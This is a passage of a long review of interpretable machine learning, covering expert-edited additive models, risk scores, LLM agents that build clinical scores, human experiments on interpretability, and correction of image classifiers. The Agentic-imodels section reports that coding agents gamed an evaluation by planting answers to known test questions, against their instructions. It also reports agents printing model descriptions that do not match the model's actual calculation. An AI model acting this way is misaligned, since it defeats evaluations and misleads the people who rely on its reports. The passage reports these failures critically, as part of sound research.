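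Hsiao and colleagues consider this an acceptable tradeoff for physically sound reasoning. At one site close to a river, where the shaking had been strong, the original model correctly predicted that the ground would not slide. But it had counted the combination of river and shaking as strong evidence against sliding, with a score of −3.7. The edited model scored the same combination at +3.2 and wrongly predicted that the ground would slide. The researchers suspect that such sites did not slide because of their soil type, which the model did not include.

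These edits are harder to justify than the asthma edit. Correcting the asthma curve may also reduce accuracy on old records, but the patients in those records received intensive care that a low risk score would have taken away. There is no similar difference between the Christchurch records and the cases the model would be used on. If the missing variable is soil, the original model is the better guide to Christchurch. The edited model might do better in a city with different soil, but the study did not test this. Adding soil type to the data would be better than using either model. An expert who wants to give up accuracy on recorded cases should be able to say how future cases will differ from them.

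An experiment with students shows how readily editing can put a person's beliefs into a model. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, asked 43 students to work with decision rules about incomes, house prices and heart disease. The students received a guideline rule that came from different data than the model had learned from. Models that students had edited by hand were right in 71.4% of cases on the guideline's data, against 49.5% for unedited models, but in only 59.8% of cases on the original data, against 78.9% for unedited models. When software helped by adjusting the students' thresholds and rearranging their rules, the models scored 75.7% on the guideline's data and 69.9% on the original data, and editing took about 3 minutes instead of 7. The guideline suited its own data by construction, but a mistaken guideline would presumably have entered the model just as easily.

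Even a correct edit may be incomplete. The pneumonia data also record wheezing and chronic lung disease, which many asthmatic patients probably have. If a physician sets the asthma curve to zero, the curves for those conditions can still lower an asthmatic patient's risk. Deleting the asthma variable and retraining could hide the problem further, because the algorithm can shift more of the effect onto variables that correlate with asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a variable changes the other curves in this way. GAM Changer helps by listing the variables that correlate with the part of the curve being edited. In the edit for patients over 100, the list showed that most of those affected were women. The physician still has to judge how much of a removed effect remains in the other curves.

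### Choosing among equally accurate risk scores

A risk score, such as the intensive care scorecards of Zhu and colleagues, is an additive model reduced to whole-number points. People used such scores long before machine learning. An early one gave prisoners 0 to 21 points to predict whether they would succeed on parole, and hospitals have used the Apgar score for newborns since the 1950s. Experts usually chose the points themselves or rounded the weights of a logistic regression.

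Rounding a good model's weights to whole numbers can ruin it. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Half of the variables drop out, and the first no longer has a larger weight than the second and third. Multiplying the weights by 3 before rounding gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which preserves much more of the original model. FasterRisk tries many such multipliers and rounds each weight up or down based on the effect on the training loss. It then divides the total by the same multiplier when converting points into a risk, so the user adds only whole numbers.

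Before rounding, FasterRisk also collects alternative models that use different variables and fit the data almost as well. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Liu and colleagues show two scores from the same mammography data, which estimate the chance that a breast lesion is cancerous:

| Finding | Points in score A | Points in score B |
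|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | – |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 | 2 |
| Age 45 or over | – | 1 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 | 3 |
| AUC on test data | 0.853 | 0.859 |

The two scores are about equally accurate overall, but they can give the same patient different risks. For a 65-year-old with an oval lesion and a circumscribed margin, score A gives −4 points, or a 13.8% risk, while score B gives −1 point, or a 21.9% risk. The data do not clearly show which score is better, so a radiologist who knows how much an oval shape should count can reasonably use that knowledge to choose between them.

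Having an expert choose among models avoids the problem in Christchurch, because every option already fits the data. It also takes less time than editing, since the expert compares finished cards. But the expert can only pick from the models the algorithm found, and if every accurate one gives asthma a negative score, choosing among them does not help. Someone also has to decide what counts as "almost as well". By default, FasterRisk keeps alternatives with a training loss up to 30% higher than that of the best model it found before rounding.

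### Language-model agents as designers

Risk-score algorithms choose among variables that people have prepared. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, which gives some of that preparation to agents, language models that can run software and act on the results. AgentScore builds checklists with one point per item. One agent proposes items from descriptions of the variables and summary statistics, without access to individual patients' records. Ordinary software discards those that predict poorly or overlap too much with others. A second agent rejects items that make no medical sense, and a third assembles the checklist.

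AgentScore's checklist for death from cystic fibrosis has four items, including a lung function result at or below 50% of the expected value, a result at or below 30%, and a fall of at least 15% from the patient's best result in five years. Two points mean high risk, so a patient at or below 30% qualifies on that test alone. Across eight hospital prediction tasks, AgentScore had a mean AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for FasterRisk and 0.73 for decision trees. A language model working without the data checks scored 0.59.

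At the end of this process, eighteen clinicians compared four of the checklists with FasterRisk's scores and were told to assume that both were equally accurate. They preferred AgentScore's version for use in practice in 81% of comparisons. The agent that checks medical sense now does what physicians did when they objected to the asthma rule. AUC doesn't measure how well the agent does this, because a rule like the asthma one improves accuracy on past records.

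Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, replaced the human reader as well. Coding agents invented new kinds of model for tables of data, each of which prints a text description of itself after training. A separate language model read only this text and answered questions such as what the described model would predict for a given case. The paper measured interpretability by the share of correct answers. The best opaque model in the comparison scored 17%. One of the agents' models predicted almost as accurately and scored 71%.

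Some agents cheated by writing the answers to known test questions into the printed text, although their instructions forbade it. Singh and colleagues caught this with 157 held-out questions. The models without these planted answers have a less obvious problem. In eight of the ten that Singh and colleagues examined closely, the printed text is optimised separately from the calculation. One of them prints a simple slope for a variable but predicts with a more detailed curve. The slope is therefore a post-hoc explanation, and it raises all the doubts about faithfulness that additive models were supposed to avoid.

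The agents' models helped other agents analyse data, improving scores on a set of research questions by 8% to 73%. Singh and colleagues did not test whether people could read the models. A physician would need to check that a model's printed text matches its calculation before relying on it.

### When there are too many curves

Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 variables and more than 4,400 terms, and its AUC of 0.783 equalled the best opaque model's. If two physicians each spent 5 minutes on every term, reading the model once would take them over 700 hours in total.

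Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms separately for each patient by how much risk they added. They showed the top six for three patients. For one, all six were medicines, most of which suggested aggressive cancer treatment. This is a sensible way to explain a single prediction, since they estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. It works less well as a safety check, because a physician who read only the top six would miss the asthma term, which lowers predicted risk and would appear near the bottom of the list.

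Physicians can check the sepsis model's pair terms only because the training settings limited the model to 10 of the 4,005 possible pairs. Hsiao and colleagues kept all ten pairs of their five variables, each as a grid of 900 cells, and corrected three of these grids with a formula instead of by hand.

A small greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 input variables, and the two physicians would need more than 8,000 hours to read one curve for each. They would learn almost nothing, because the brightness of one pixel has no fixed medical meaning. If the patient stands slightly to the left, a pixel that showed lung now shows rib. The medical meaning lies in patterns across thousands of pixels, which an additive model of single variables and pairs cannot represent.

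Words cause similar problems. The sepsis model can use "fever" as a variable because the notes are short and the word usually means that the child has a fever. In a longer record, a variable for the word would have the same value for "fever" and "no fever". Adding a term for the pair "no" and "fever" would not fix this, because the "no" might come from "no cough". A vocabulary of 30,000 words would also produce about 450 million pairs.

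The pneumonia model used chest X-rays only through entries such as "lung collapse" and "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs). Someone had to look at each patient's image and record those findings before the model could add them up.

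## People as the measure of interpretability, from 2017

Researchers have often called a model interpretable because it took a form that looked readable, such as a short list of rules or a set of curves, and then worked on its accuracy. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described this standard as "you'll know it when you see it". They defined interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms. Under that definition, whether a model is interpretable depends partly on the people who use it, so researchers have to run experiments with people to find out.

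Doshi-Velez and Kim also argued, like Lipton, that people need an explanation when a system's stated goal leaves something out. For example, a clinical system may choose treatments based only on how well they control cholesterol, not on whether patients will keep taking them. A physician who can follow the system's reasoning might notice this gap. A machine that sorts letters by postal code does not need an explanation, because engineers understand the problem well and have tested the solution in practice.

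### Three levels of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of interpretability into three levels:

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Domain experts | The real task, or a shortened version of it | Physicians diagnose patients with the help of an explanation |
| Human-grounded | Usually laypeople | A simplified task | People predict a model's output from its explanation |
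| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A computer calculates a proxy measure | A program compares the depths of two decision trees |

Application-grounded tests give the most direct evidence, but they take a lot of experts' time. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, intensive care physicians went one at a time into a simulation suite, where a researcher played the bedside nurse. They examined a mannequin, reviewed patient data and prescribed fluids and blood pressure drugs for six sepsis cases, some with safe AI advice and some with unsafe advice. Three doctors first had to write the cases and test them on colleagues, who agreed with the safe and unsafe ratings 93% of the time.

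Human-grounded tests are cheaper because laypeople can take part. Researchers can ask people which of two explanations is better, or what change to a case would change the model's answer. The most common test is forward simulation, in which a person sees an explanation and a new case and predicts the model's output. The person has to give the model's answer even when it is wrong, so the test measures understanding of the model rather than knowledge of the subject. Singh and colleagues later gave this test to a language model instead of a person.

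Forward simulation does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model, because people who studied a false explanation, such as the one in Rudin's rearrest example, would still predict most of the model's outputs correctly.

A proxy measure is a number computed from a model, such as the depth of a decision tree, that stands in for how well people understand the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted proxy measures mainly where experiments with people had already supported them. To find out which proxies suit which purposes, they imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and the measured performance in each cell. Filling it would be expensive, because even ten tasks and ten methods would require 100 experiments in real applications.

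### Searching for a model that people can follow

A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim joined a team that used people's performance to choose the model itself. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, started from a standard formula in statistics:

chosen model = the M that maximises p(X | M) × p(M)

The likelihood, p(X | M), is high when a candidate model M fits the data X. The prior, p(M), expresses how much the designer favours M for reasons other than its fit. Designers who want interpretable models usually write a formula for p(M) that rewards a proxy for interpretability, such as using few variables. Lage and colleagues instead estimated p(M) by timing people.

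They began with the likelihood, because a computer can calculate it without human work. They defined it so that every model above an accuracy threshold counted as equally good, and discarded the rest. The threshold was 95% for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and 80% for predicting from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both thresholds were a little below the best accuracy that decision trees could reach, which left room for a variety of models. The team trained 500 trees for each dataset.

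The next step was to measure how easily people could simulate a tree. A participant saw the tree and a case, and worked out the tree's answer. The score for case x and model M was:

score(x, M) = T_max − T(x, M) if T(x, M) ≤ T_max, and 0 otherwise

T(x, M) is the average time people took, and T_max is a cap that excludes extreme values. The prior is proportional to the average score over all cases, which the team estimated from a sample of N cases:

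p(M) ∝ (1/N) Σ score(x_n, M)

Suppose the cap is 60 seconds and people take 20 seconds on one case and 30 on another. The scores are 40 and 30, and the tree's average is 35. The formula gives a quick wrong answer as much credit as a quick right one. This probably mattered little here, because participants answered more than 85% of the questions correctly.

Timing people on all 500 trees would have taken too long, so Lage and colleagues used a Gaussian process to decide which tree to test next. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that estimates an unknown quantity from similar examples and also calculates how uncertain each estimate is. In this case it estimated the response time for an untested tree from the times for tested trees that relied on similar variables. The team then tested the tree with the lowest value of:

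μ(M) − κσ(M)

μ is the estimated time, σ is the uncertainty, and κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The team set κ to 1. If one tree has an estimate of 30 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, its value is 28. A tree with an estimate of 33 and an uncertainty of 8 has a value of 25, so people test that one next, because it has a better chance of being very fast. Their times go back into the Gaussian process, and the cycle repeats.

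Each run had ten rounds, and each round was a quiz of eight questions about one tree. Nine people took the mushroom quizzes and seven took the census quizzes. At an assumed 30 seconds per answer, ten rounds with nine people take 10 × 8 × 9 × 30 seconds, or 6 hours of human work. Testing all 500 trees this way would take 300 hours.

### What the search found

Before involving people, Lage and colleagues compared four proxy measures for trees: number of nodes, average path length to an answer, total number of variables, and average number of variables on a path. The best tree by one measure often ranked poorly by another, so a designer who optimises the wrong proxy can miss the trees people would find easiest. In further simulations, calculating the right measure on a small sample of cases often worked better than calculating the wrong one exactly. This supports asking a few people a few questions,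 even though their answers are noisy.

In the human runs, response times fell over the ten rounds. The search ended with a tree with few nodes and short paths on the mushroom data, and a tree with few variables on the census data. People may therefore need different kinds of simplicity for different tasks. Lage and colleagues also cite a case where doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

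The evidence for this is weak because the differences between trees were not statistically significant with so few participants, all of whom were machine learning researchers. Part of the speed-up could also have come from practice. When the team checked this by having one person take the same quiz ten times, that person became about 2 seconds faster, much less than the improvement in the main runs. The final trees were about as fast to use as the best trees by the proxy measures. People were therefore useful mainly for showing which proxy suited each dataset, which nobody had known in advance.

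Lage and colleagues first hoped to use online crowdworkers. In a pilot, 33 workers took an average of 31.6 seconds per question on a tree with medium-length paths, and 24 others took 30.9 seconds on a tree with long paths. The standard errors, 3.0 and 2.3 seconds, were too large to tell which tree was easier. A full run with groups of this size would have cost about $1,000 and still given noisy results. The researchers in the main runs answered questions about every tree, which removed much of the variation between people. Calling the same crowdworkers back for each new quiz would have been difficult.

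The runs with human participants used only decision trees. People can't simulate a neural network by looking at it, so for networks the team planned to show them a small decision tree that imitates the network near one case. To build this tree, a program creates 10,000 slight variations of the case, records the network's answers and fits the simplest tree that agrees with at least 90% of them. Lage and colleagues tried this on 250 networks that predicted the type of forest on a piece of land, but they used the proxy measures as simulated human scores. The method found better-scoring networks than random choice.

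With real participants, this version would measure how easy the stand-ins are to read. Each stand-in may disagree with the network on up to a tenth of nearby cases, which is the problem Rudin raised about separate explanations. A stand-in also covers only one neighbourhood, and in the simulations, ranking the networks reliably took more sampled cases than ranking the trees.

### Speed and agreement

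Lage and colleagues measured speed because they had no particular use for the models in mind. A hospital would care more about outcomes such as whether physicians make more accurate decisions with the model, whether they trust it too much or too little, and whether they notice when it is wrong. A readable model can improve one of these and worsen another.

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, combined speed and agreement in one number. They asked crowdworkers to sort book descriptions into nine categories and to judge whether film reviews were positive. Some workers saw an explanation of the model's prediction, but not the prediction itself. The measure was:

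information transfer rate = I(human answers; model answers) / average response time

I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one set of answers reduces uncertainty about the other. If a task has two equally common answers and a person always matches the model, the mutual information is 1 bit per answer. At 10 seconds per answer, the rate is 0.1 bits per second. Explanations more than doubled the workers' productivity.

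This is good evidence that explanations can speed up labelling, but weaker evidence that the workers understood the model. The model was right in nearly nine cases out of ten, so a worker could usually agree with it just by reading the review. An explanation that points to the word "terrible" also saves reading time, even if the worker learns nothing about the model.

To measure excessive trust, Schmidt and Biessmann divided the information transfer rate between human and model answers by the rate between human and correct answers. A ratio above 1 means that people's answers share more information with the model's answers than with the correct ones. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. A person who always agrees with it shares 1 bit with the model and about 0.53 bits with the correct answers, for a ratio of 1.9. Someone who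 always answers correctly has a ratio of 0.53. Schmidt and Biessmann wanted the ratio to reflect hesitation as well, but both rates are divided by the same average response time, so it cancels out.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured several outcomes separately in four experiments with 3,800 online participants. The participants used a linear model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. Some saw a model with two variables (number of bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one with eight. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its prediction. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour came almost entirely from the presentation.

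In the first experiment, each participant practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could read the two-variable model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-variable model as a black box. They did report slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. People with any model were more accurate on ordinary apartments than people without one, but they would have been even more accurate if they had accepted every prediction.

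The last apartment tested whether people could catch a mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could read the weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then varied the experiment to find out why:

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of visible weights on correcting the mistake |
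|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction; half saw a warning about unusual apartments | People corrected it less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

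Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible weights distracted people from the apartment. The harm did not appear in the third experiment, where people had already looked at each apartment on its own. People who had just worked out the model's high price may also have stayed close to that number. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the harm returned in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the model's prediction. The warning made people in both groups more sceptical of the overpriced apartments. People who saw all eight weights had the most to read, and in the first two experiments they did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments.

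The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A person who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure also did not differ significantly between the readable two-variable model and the opaque eight-variable one. Describing the opaque model as a human expert did not matter either.

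Despite these results, readable models can still help people find errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the model's weights and noticing that the one for bathrooms was too high. Inspecting a model for faults, as physicians did with the sepsis curves, is a different job from using it on one case after another. The experiments tested the second job, with laypeople and a single simple model. For that job, a warning about unusual cases or a first estimate made without the model seems more useful than a display of every weight. A hospital could adopt either measure cheaply, although the warning requires software that can recognise an unusual patient.

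### Data scientists who trusted the plots

Inspecting a model for faults is also harder than it looks. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income from census data and one of two tools for understanding it. Six used additive models. The other five used SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for each prediction among the input variables, to explain an opaque model of about the same accuracy.

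Kaur and colleagues had built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, as can happen when software fills in missing values with the average. This produced a spike at 38 in the plots, which only 4 of the 11 participants questioned. One who saw it reasoned, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one participant noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category, while ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not suit the present. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the team gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

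Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the real plots, and the others saw plots with rearranged labels that made the least important variables look the most important. The second group had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to express suspicion in their comments and rated it about as ready for use. Overall, about two-thirds rated the model as ready. Only 5.6% could accurately explain the scale on the plots for single predictions, and only 1.9% could do so for the curves.

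People read the additive models' plots more accurately than SHAP's, with less mental effort, and lost more confidence in the model when the plots were false. But they were no less willing to put a faulty model into use. Caruana, who had worked on the pneumonia models, co-wrote the study.

Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports a related pattern in interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies. Model builders, model users and people who look for faults in models relied on explanations partly to gain one another's trust. A high trust rating may therefore reflect confidence in colleagues or in a well-known tool as much as understanding of the model.

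Experience helped somewhat. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who had worked with machine learning longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that novices used such tools out of curiosity, while experts were more concerned with efficiency and caution.

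### Broad claims from a few case studies

Most new tools for inspecting models are never tested in experiments like these. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) reviewed 52 papers about visualization tools meant to help people understand or improve machine learning models. Every paper supported its tool with at least one case study in which someone used the tool and reached an insight, but only eight measured how well users performed.

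The insights rarely led to a measured improvement. Twenty-seven papers described someone changing a model or its data because of what the tool had shown, and that person was an expert other than the authors in only 15 of them. Nineteen papers described or measured the effect of a change, so over 60% of the papers gave no concrete evidence that the tool had improved anything, although many presented their case studies as proof that human knowledge is valuable.

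Subramonyam and Hullman also found that teams often asked the same few experts to help design a tool and then to judge it. Many papers used familiar datasets, such as the MNIST handwritten-digit dataset. A team that already knows which digits a network confuses can build a display that shows this confusion, but a hospital needs a tool that reveals faults nobody knows about. Kaur and colleagues could measure how well tools revealed faults unknown to their users because the researchers had planted the faults themselves and knew how many there were.

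The 52 papers were sampled from those whose stated aim was to help people change a model, so the figures may not apply to all visualization research. Subramonyam and Hullman accepted exploratory case studies but wanted authors to limit their claims to what was tested. They also wanted authors to report how long users took to learn a tool, where users became confused, and how the model performed before and after users changed it.

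### Clinicians and a biased model

A clinical experiment can also give a misleadingly good result if the AI never makes a mistake. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped people judge cases remotely, but all the diagnostic advice in the experiment was correct. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have made them more accurate, including explanations that led them to accept all advice without thinking.

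*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave clinicians both good and bad AI advice. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They diagnosed two of the patients without AI. For six others, they saw predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

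| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy from 73% without AI to about 62%, or 64% with explanations. The difference between 62% and 64% was not statistically significant. Explanations may have helped slightly, but they clearly did not restore the lost accuracy. The study was a survey with written cases, so clinicians could not examine a patient or ask a colleague to look at the X-ray.

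The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays, and they often made the bias visible. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model predicted pneumonia and the heat map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. To reject the prediction, clinicians had to realize that low bone density is not evidence of a lung infection and that the model might therefore be wrong. A highlight over the lungs would have been even harder to judge, because a heat map shows which areas influenced the prediction but not what the model detected there.

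## Specialists annotate and audit diagnostic image classifiers, from 2017

A physician can redraw a faulty curve in an additive model, but a network that works on pixels has no such curves. If a heat map highlights an area outside the lungs, a radiologist can see that something is wrong but has nothing to edit. Since 2017, researchers have used specialists' knowledge of images in other ways. They have asked specialists to mark the parts of a picture that should not matter, draw the tissues in an eye scan, trace the edges of breast lesions, and describe how two generated photographs of the same mole differ.

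### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term to the training loss that penalises a network for relying on pixels an expert has marked as irrelevant. They measured reliance with the input gradient, which is how much the network's output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. The loss is:

loss = Σ −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ (A_nd × g_nd)² + λ₂ Σ θ_i²

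The part before λ₁ is the ordinary loss for wrong answers, which compares ŷ_nk, the network's probability for class k on image n, with the correct answer y_nk. In the penalty, g_nd is the gradient for pixel d of image n. A_nd is 1 if the expert marked that pixel and 0 otherwise, so unmarked pixels add nothing to the penalty. The λ₂ part is a standard term that keeps the parameters θ small. If λ₁ is 1,000 and a marked pixel has a gradient of 0.2, the penalty for that pixel is 1,000 × 0.2² = 40, and halving the gradient would cut it to 10.

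Ross and colleagues penalised sensitivity to irrelevant pixels rather than rewarding sensitivity to relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant pixel's gradient should be.

They tested the method on MNIST digits with a small grey square added in one corner. In the training images, the square's shade identified the digit, with a brightness of 180 for images of a 3 and 80 for images of a 7. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for digits without squares.

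Such marks can also reduce the number of labelled examples a network needs. In a toy dataset of 25-pixel images, the four corner pixels determined the answer. An ordinary network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy, but fewer than 100 were enough when the researchers marked the other 21 pixels as irrelevant. This is a best case, since they had built the dataset and knew which pixels mattered.

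A radiologist would find the marking harder. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that experts may struggle to mark inputs that mean nothing individually, such as pixels. Choosing λ₁ is also difficult, because engineers normally pick such settings by testing on held-out data. If the held-out images contain the same giveaway squares, the setting that gives the expert's marks no weight can score best. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss.

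If no expert can say what is irrelevant, a program can train one network, then train another with a penalty for relying on the same pixels, so that it has to find a different solution. An expert then chooses among the networks, much as a radiologist might choose among FasterRisk's scores. In the digit experiment, the second network already matched the accuracy achieved on digits without squares, although some later networks went back to using the squares.

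### Correcting explanations in a loop

Marking irrelevant pixels before training only works if the expert can anticipate the fault. In 2019, Teso and Kersting proposed a loop in which the expert sees the network's reasons and corrects them as it learns. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe the steps:

1. The program trains a model on the images that already have labels.
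2. It picks an unlabelled image and shows the expert the model's prediction and an explanation, such as a heat map.
3. The expert corrects the prediction if it is wrong. If it is right but the explanation points to something irrelevant, the expert marks that part of the image.
4. The program makes copies of the image with the same label but with the marked part scrambled or replaced, and adds them to the training data.
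5. It retrains the model and starts again, until the model is good enough or the expert's time runs out.

An expert who only supplied labels would miss cases where the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason, because the label needs no correction. The altered copies teach the model that the marked part does not determine the answer. They work with any model, whereas Ross and colleagues' penalty requires a model with gradients.

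On pictures of clothing with giveaway squares like those in the digit experiment, a network without corrections scored 48%. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised the score to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, the same as with the gradient penalty. A simulated annotator made all the corrections without error, so the experiment shows that accurate corrections work, but not how many a real expert would have to make.

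Correcting a model can also lower its test score. In a set of animal and vehicle photographs, only the horse pictures carried a source tag, and the network had learned to recognise horses by the tag. After the correction it ignored the tag, and its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The test photographs presumably had the same tags, so relying on them had raised accuracy, as the asthma pattern did on old pneumonia records.

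In *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023) list principles for exchanging explanations and feedback with users. These include making explanations faithful and as complete as possible without overwhelming the user, always acting on feedback, and making feedback easy to undo. They found that no general method satisfied all the principles. Completeness and readability conflict badly for images, because a full account of how a network used every pixel would overwhelm anyone.

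### Sugar beet leaves on agar

Schramowski and colleagues also tried correction on a real scientific problem, telling healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. Their 2,410 images showed small leaf discs on agar, a nutrient gel. The images were hyperspectral, meaning they recorded many more wavelengths than an ordinary colour photograph. A network's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 99%, which was suspicious because about half of the infected samples had no visible spots.

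Heat maps showed that the network recognised infected samples by the agar gel under the leaves, which reflected light slightly differently from the gel under healthy leaves. The team found this by using software to group similar heat maps, so nobody had to go through them one at a time. The software found one group for each answer, and in the group for infected samples the network ignored even obvious spots on the leaves.

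A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis. The team therefore made a mask for every image, covering everything except the leaf, and retrained the network with the penalty of Ross and colleagues. They applied it to a heat map from one of the network's last layers instead of to single pixels. The retrained network relied only on the leaf, and often on the spots.

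Clean heat maps are weak evidence in this case, because the team had adjusted the strength of the penalty until the maps looked right. Training against a heat map could also hide a network's reliance on the background without removing it. The team's other test avoids this problem. They replaced the background in the test images with a uniform average value, so that it no longer gave away the answer:

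| Background in the test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

Guessing would achieve 50% accuracy. The correction clearly helped, but the corrected network still lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may still have relied partly on the agar, or the artificial backgrounds may themselves have caused errors.

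Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, repeat an older criticism that heat maps often describe a model without producing a claim that a test could refute. In the sugar beet study, the heat maps did lead to a testable claim, because they suggested that the network depended on the agar, and changing the agar confirmed it.

The correction failed on ordinary colour versions of the same images. The researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000, but no setting stopped the network from using the background in every training run. The corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range, so the colour images may have contained too little information about the disease. After an expert rules out irrelevant features, the network still needs relevant ones that it can learn from the same data.

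The physiologist's rule was also unusually easy to state, because the leaf and the agar occupy different pixels. A dermatologist who wants a network to use the border of a mole and ignore the lighting cannot separate the two by pixel, because the lighting also affects the border's pixels.

Schramowski and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which 106 people watched a simulated AI learn a simple rule about black and white squares. The group that saw explanations settle on the wrong rule trusted the AI less than the other groups did, even though its predictions became perfect. The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues studied were much more forgiving of strange plots. One likely reason for the difference is that participants in the online experiment had been told the right rule. Specialists often don't know the right rule, and Schramowski and colleagues note that even an expert cannot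 be sure what a valid explanation looks like at an early stage of plant disease.

### Drawing a tissue map before the diagnosis

Engineers can build a network with a stage that specialists can read, instead of correcting the network's reasons afterward. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system for optical coherence tomography, which uses reflected infrared light to make three-dimensional scans of the retina. The team came from the AI company DeepMind, Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London.

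Their system has two networks. The first turns the scan into a tissue map, which assigns each point to one of 15 classes, including normal layers of the eye, signs of disease and faults in the image. The second receives only this map, estimates the probability of several diseases, and recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

People drew tissue maps by hand to train the mapping network. They mapped only about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans, or roughly 2,600 slices in total. This took about as much work as mapping 21 full scans, but covered far more patients and diseases. At an assumed 10 minutes a slice, the drawing would take about 440 hours, compared with almost 19,000 hours for every slice of all 877 scans. The team trained the referral network on 14,884 scans, which needed only a diagnosis and a referral decision because the mapping network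 produced their maps.

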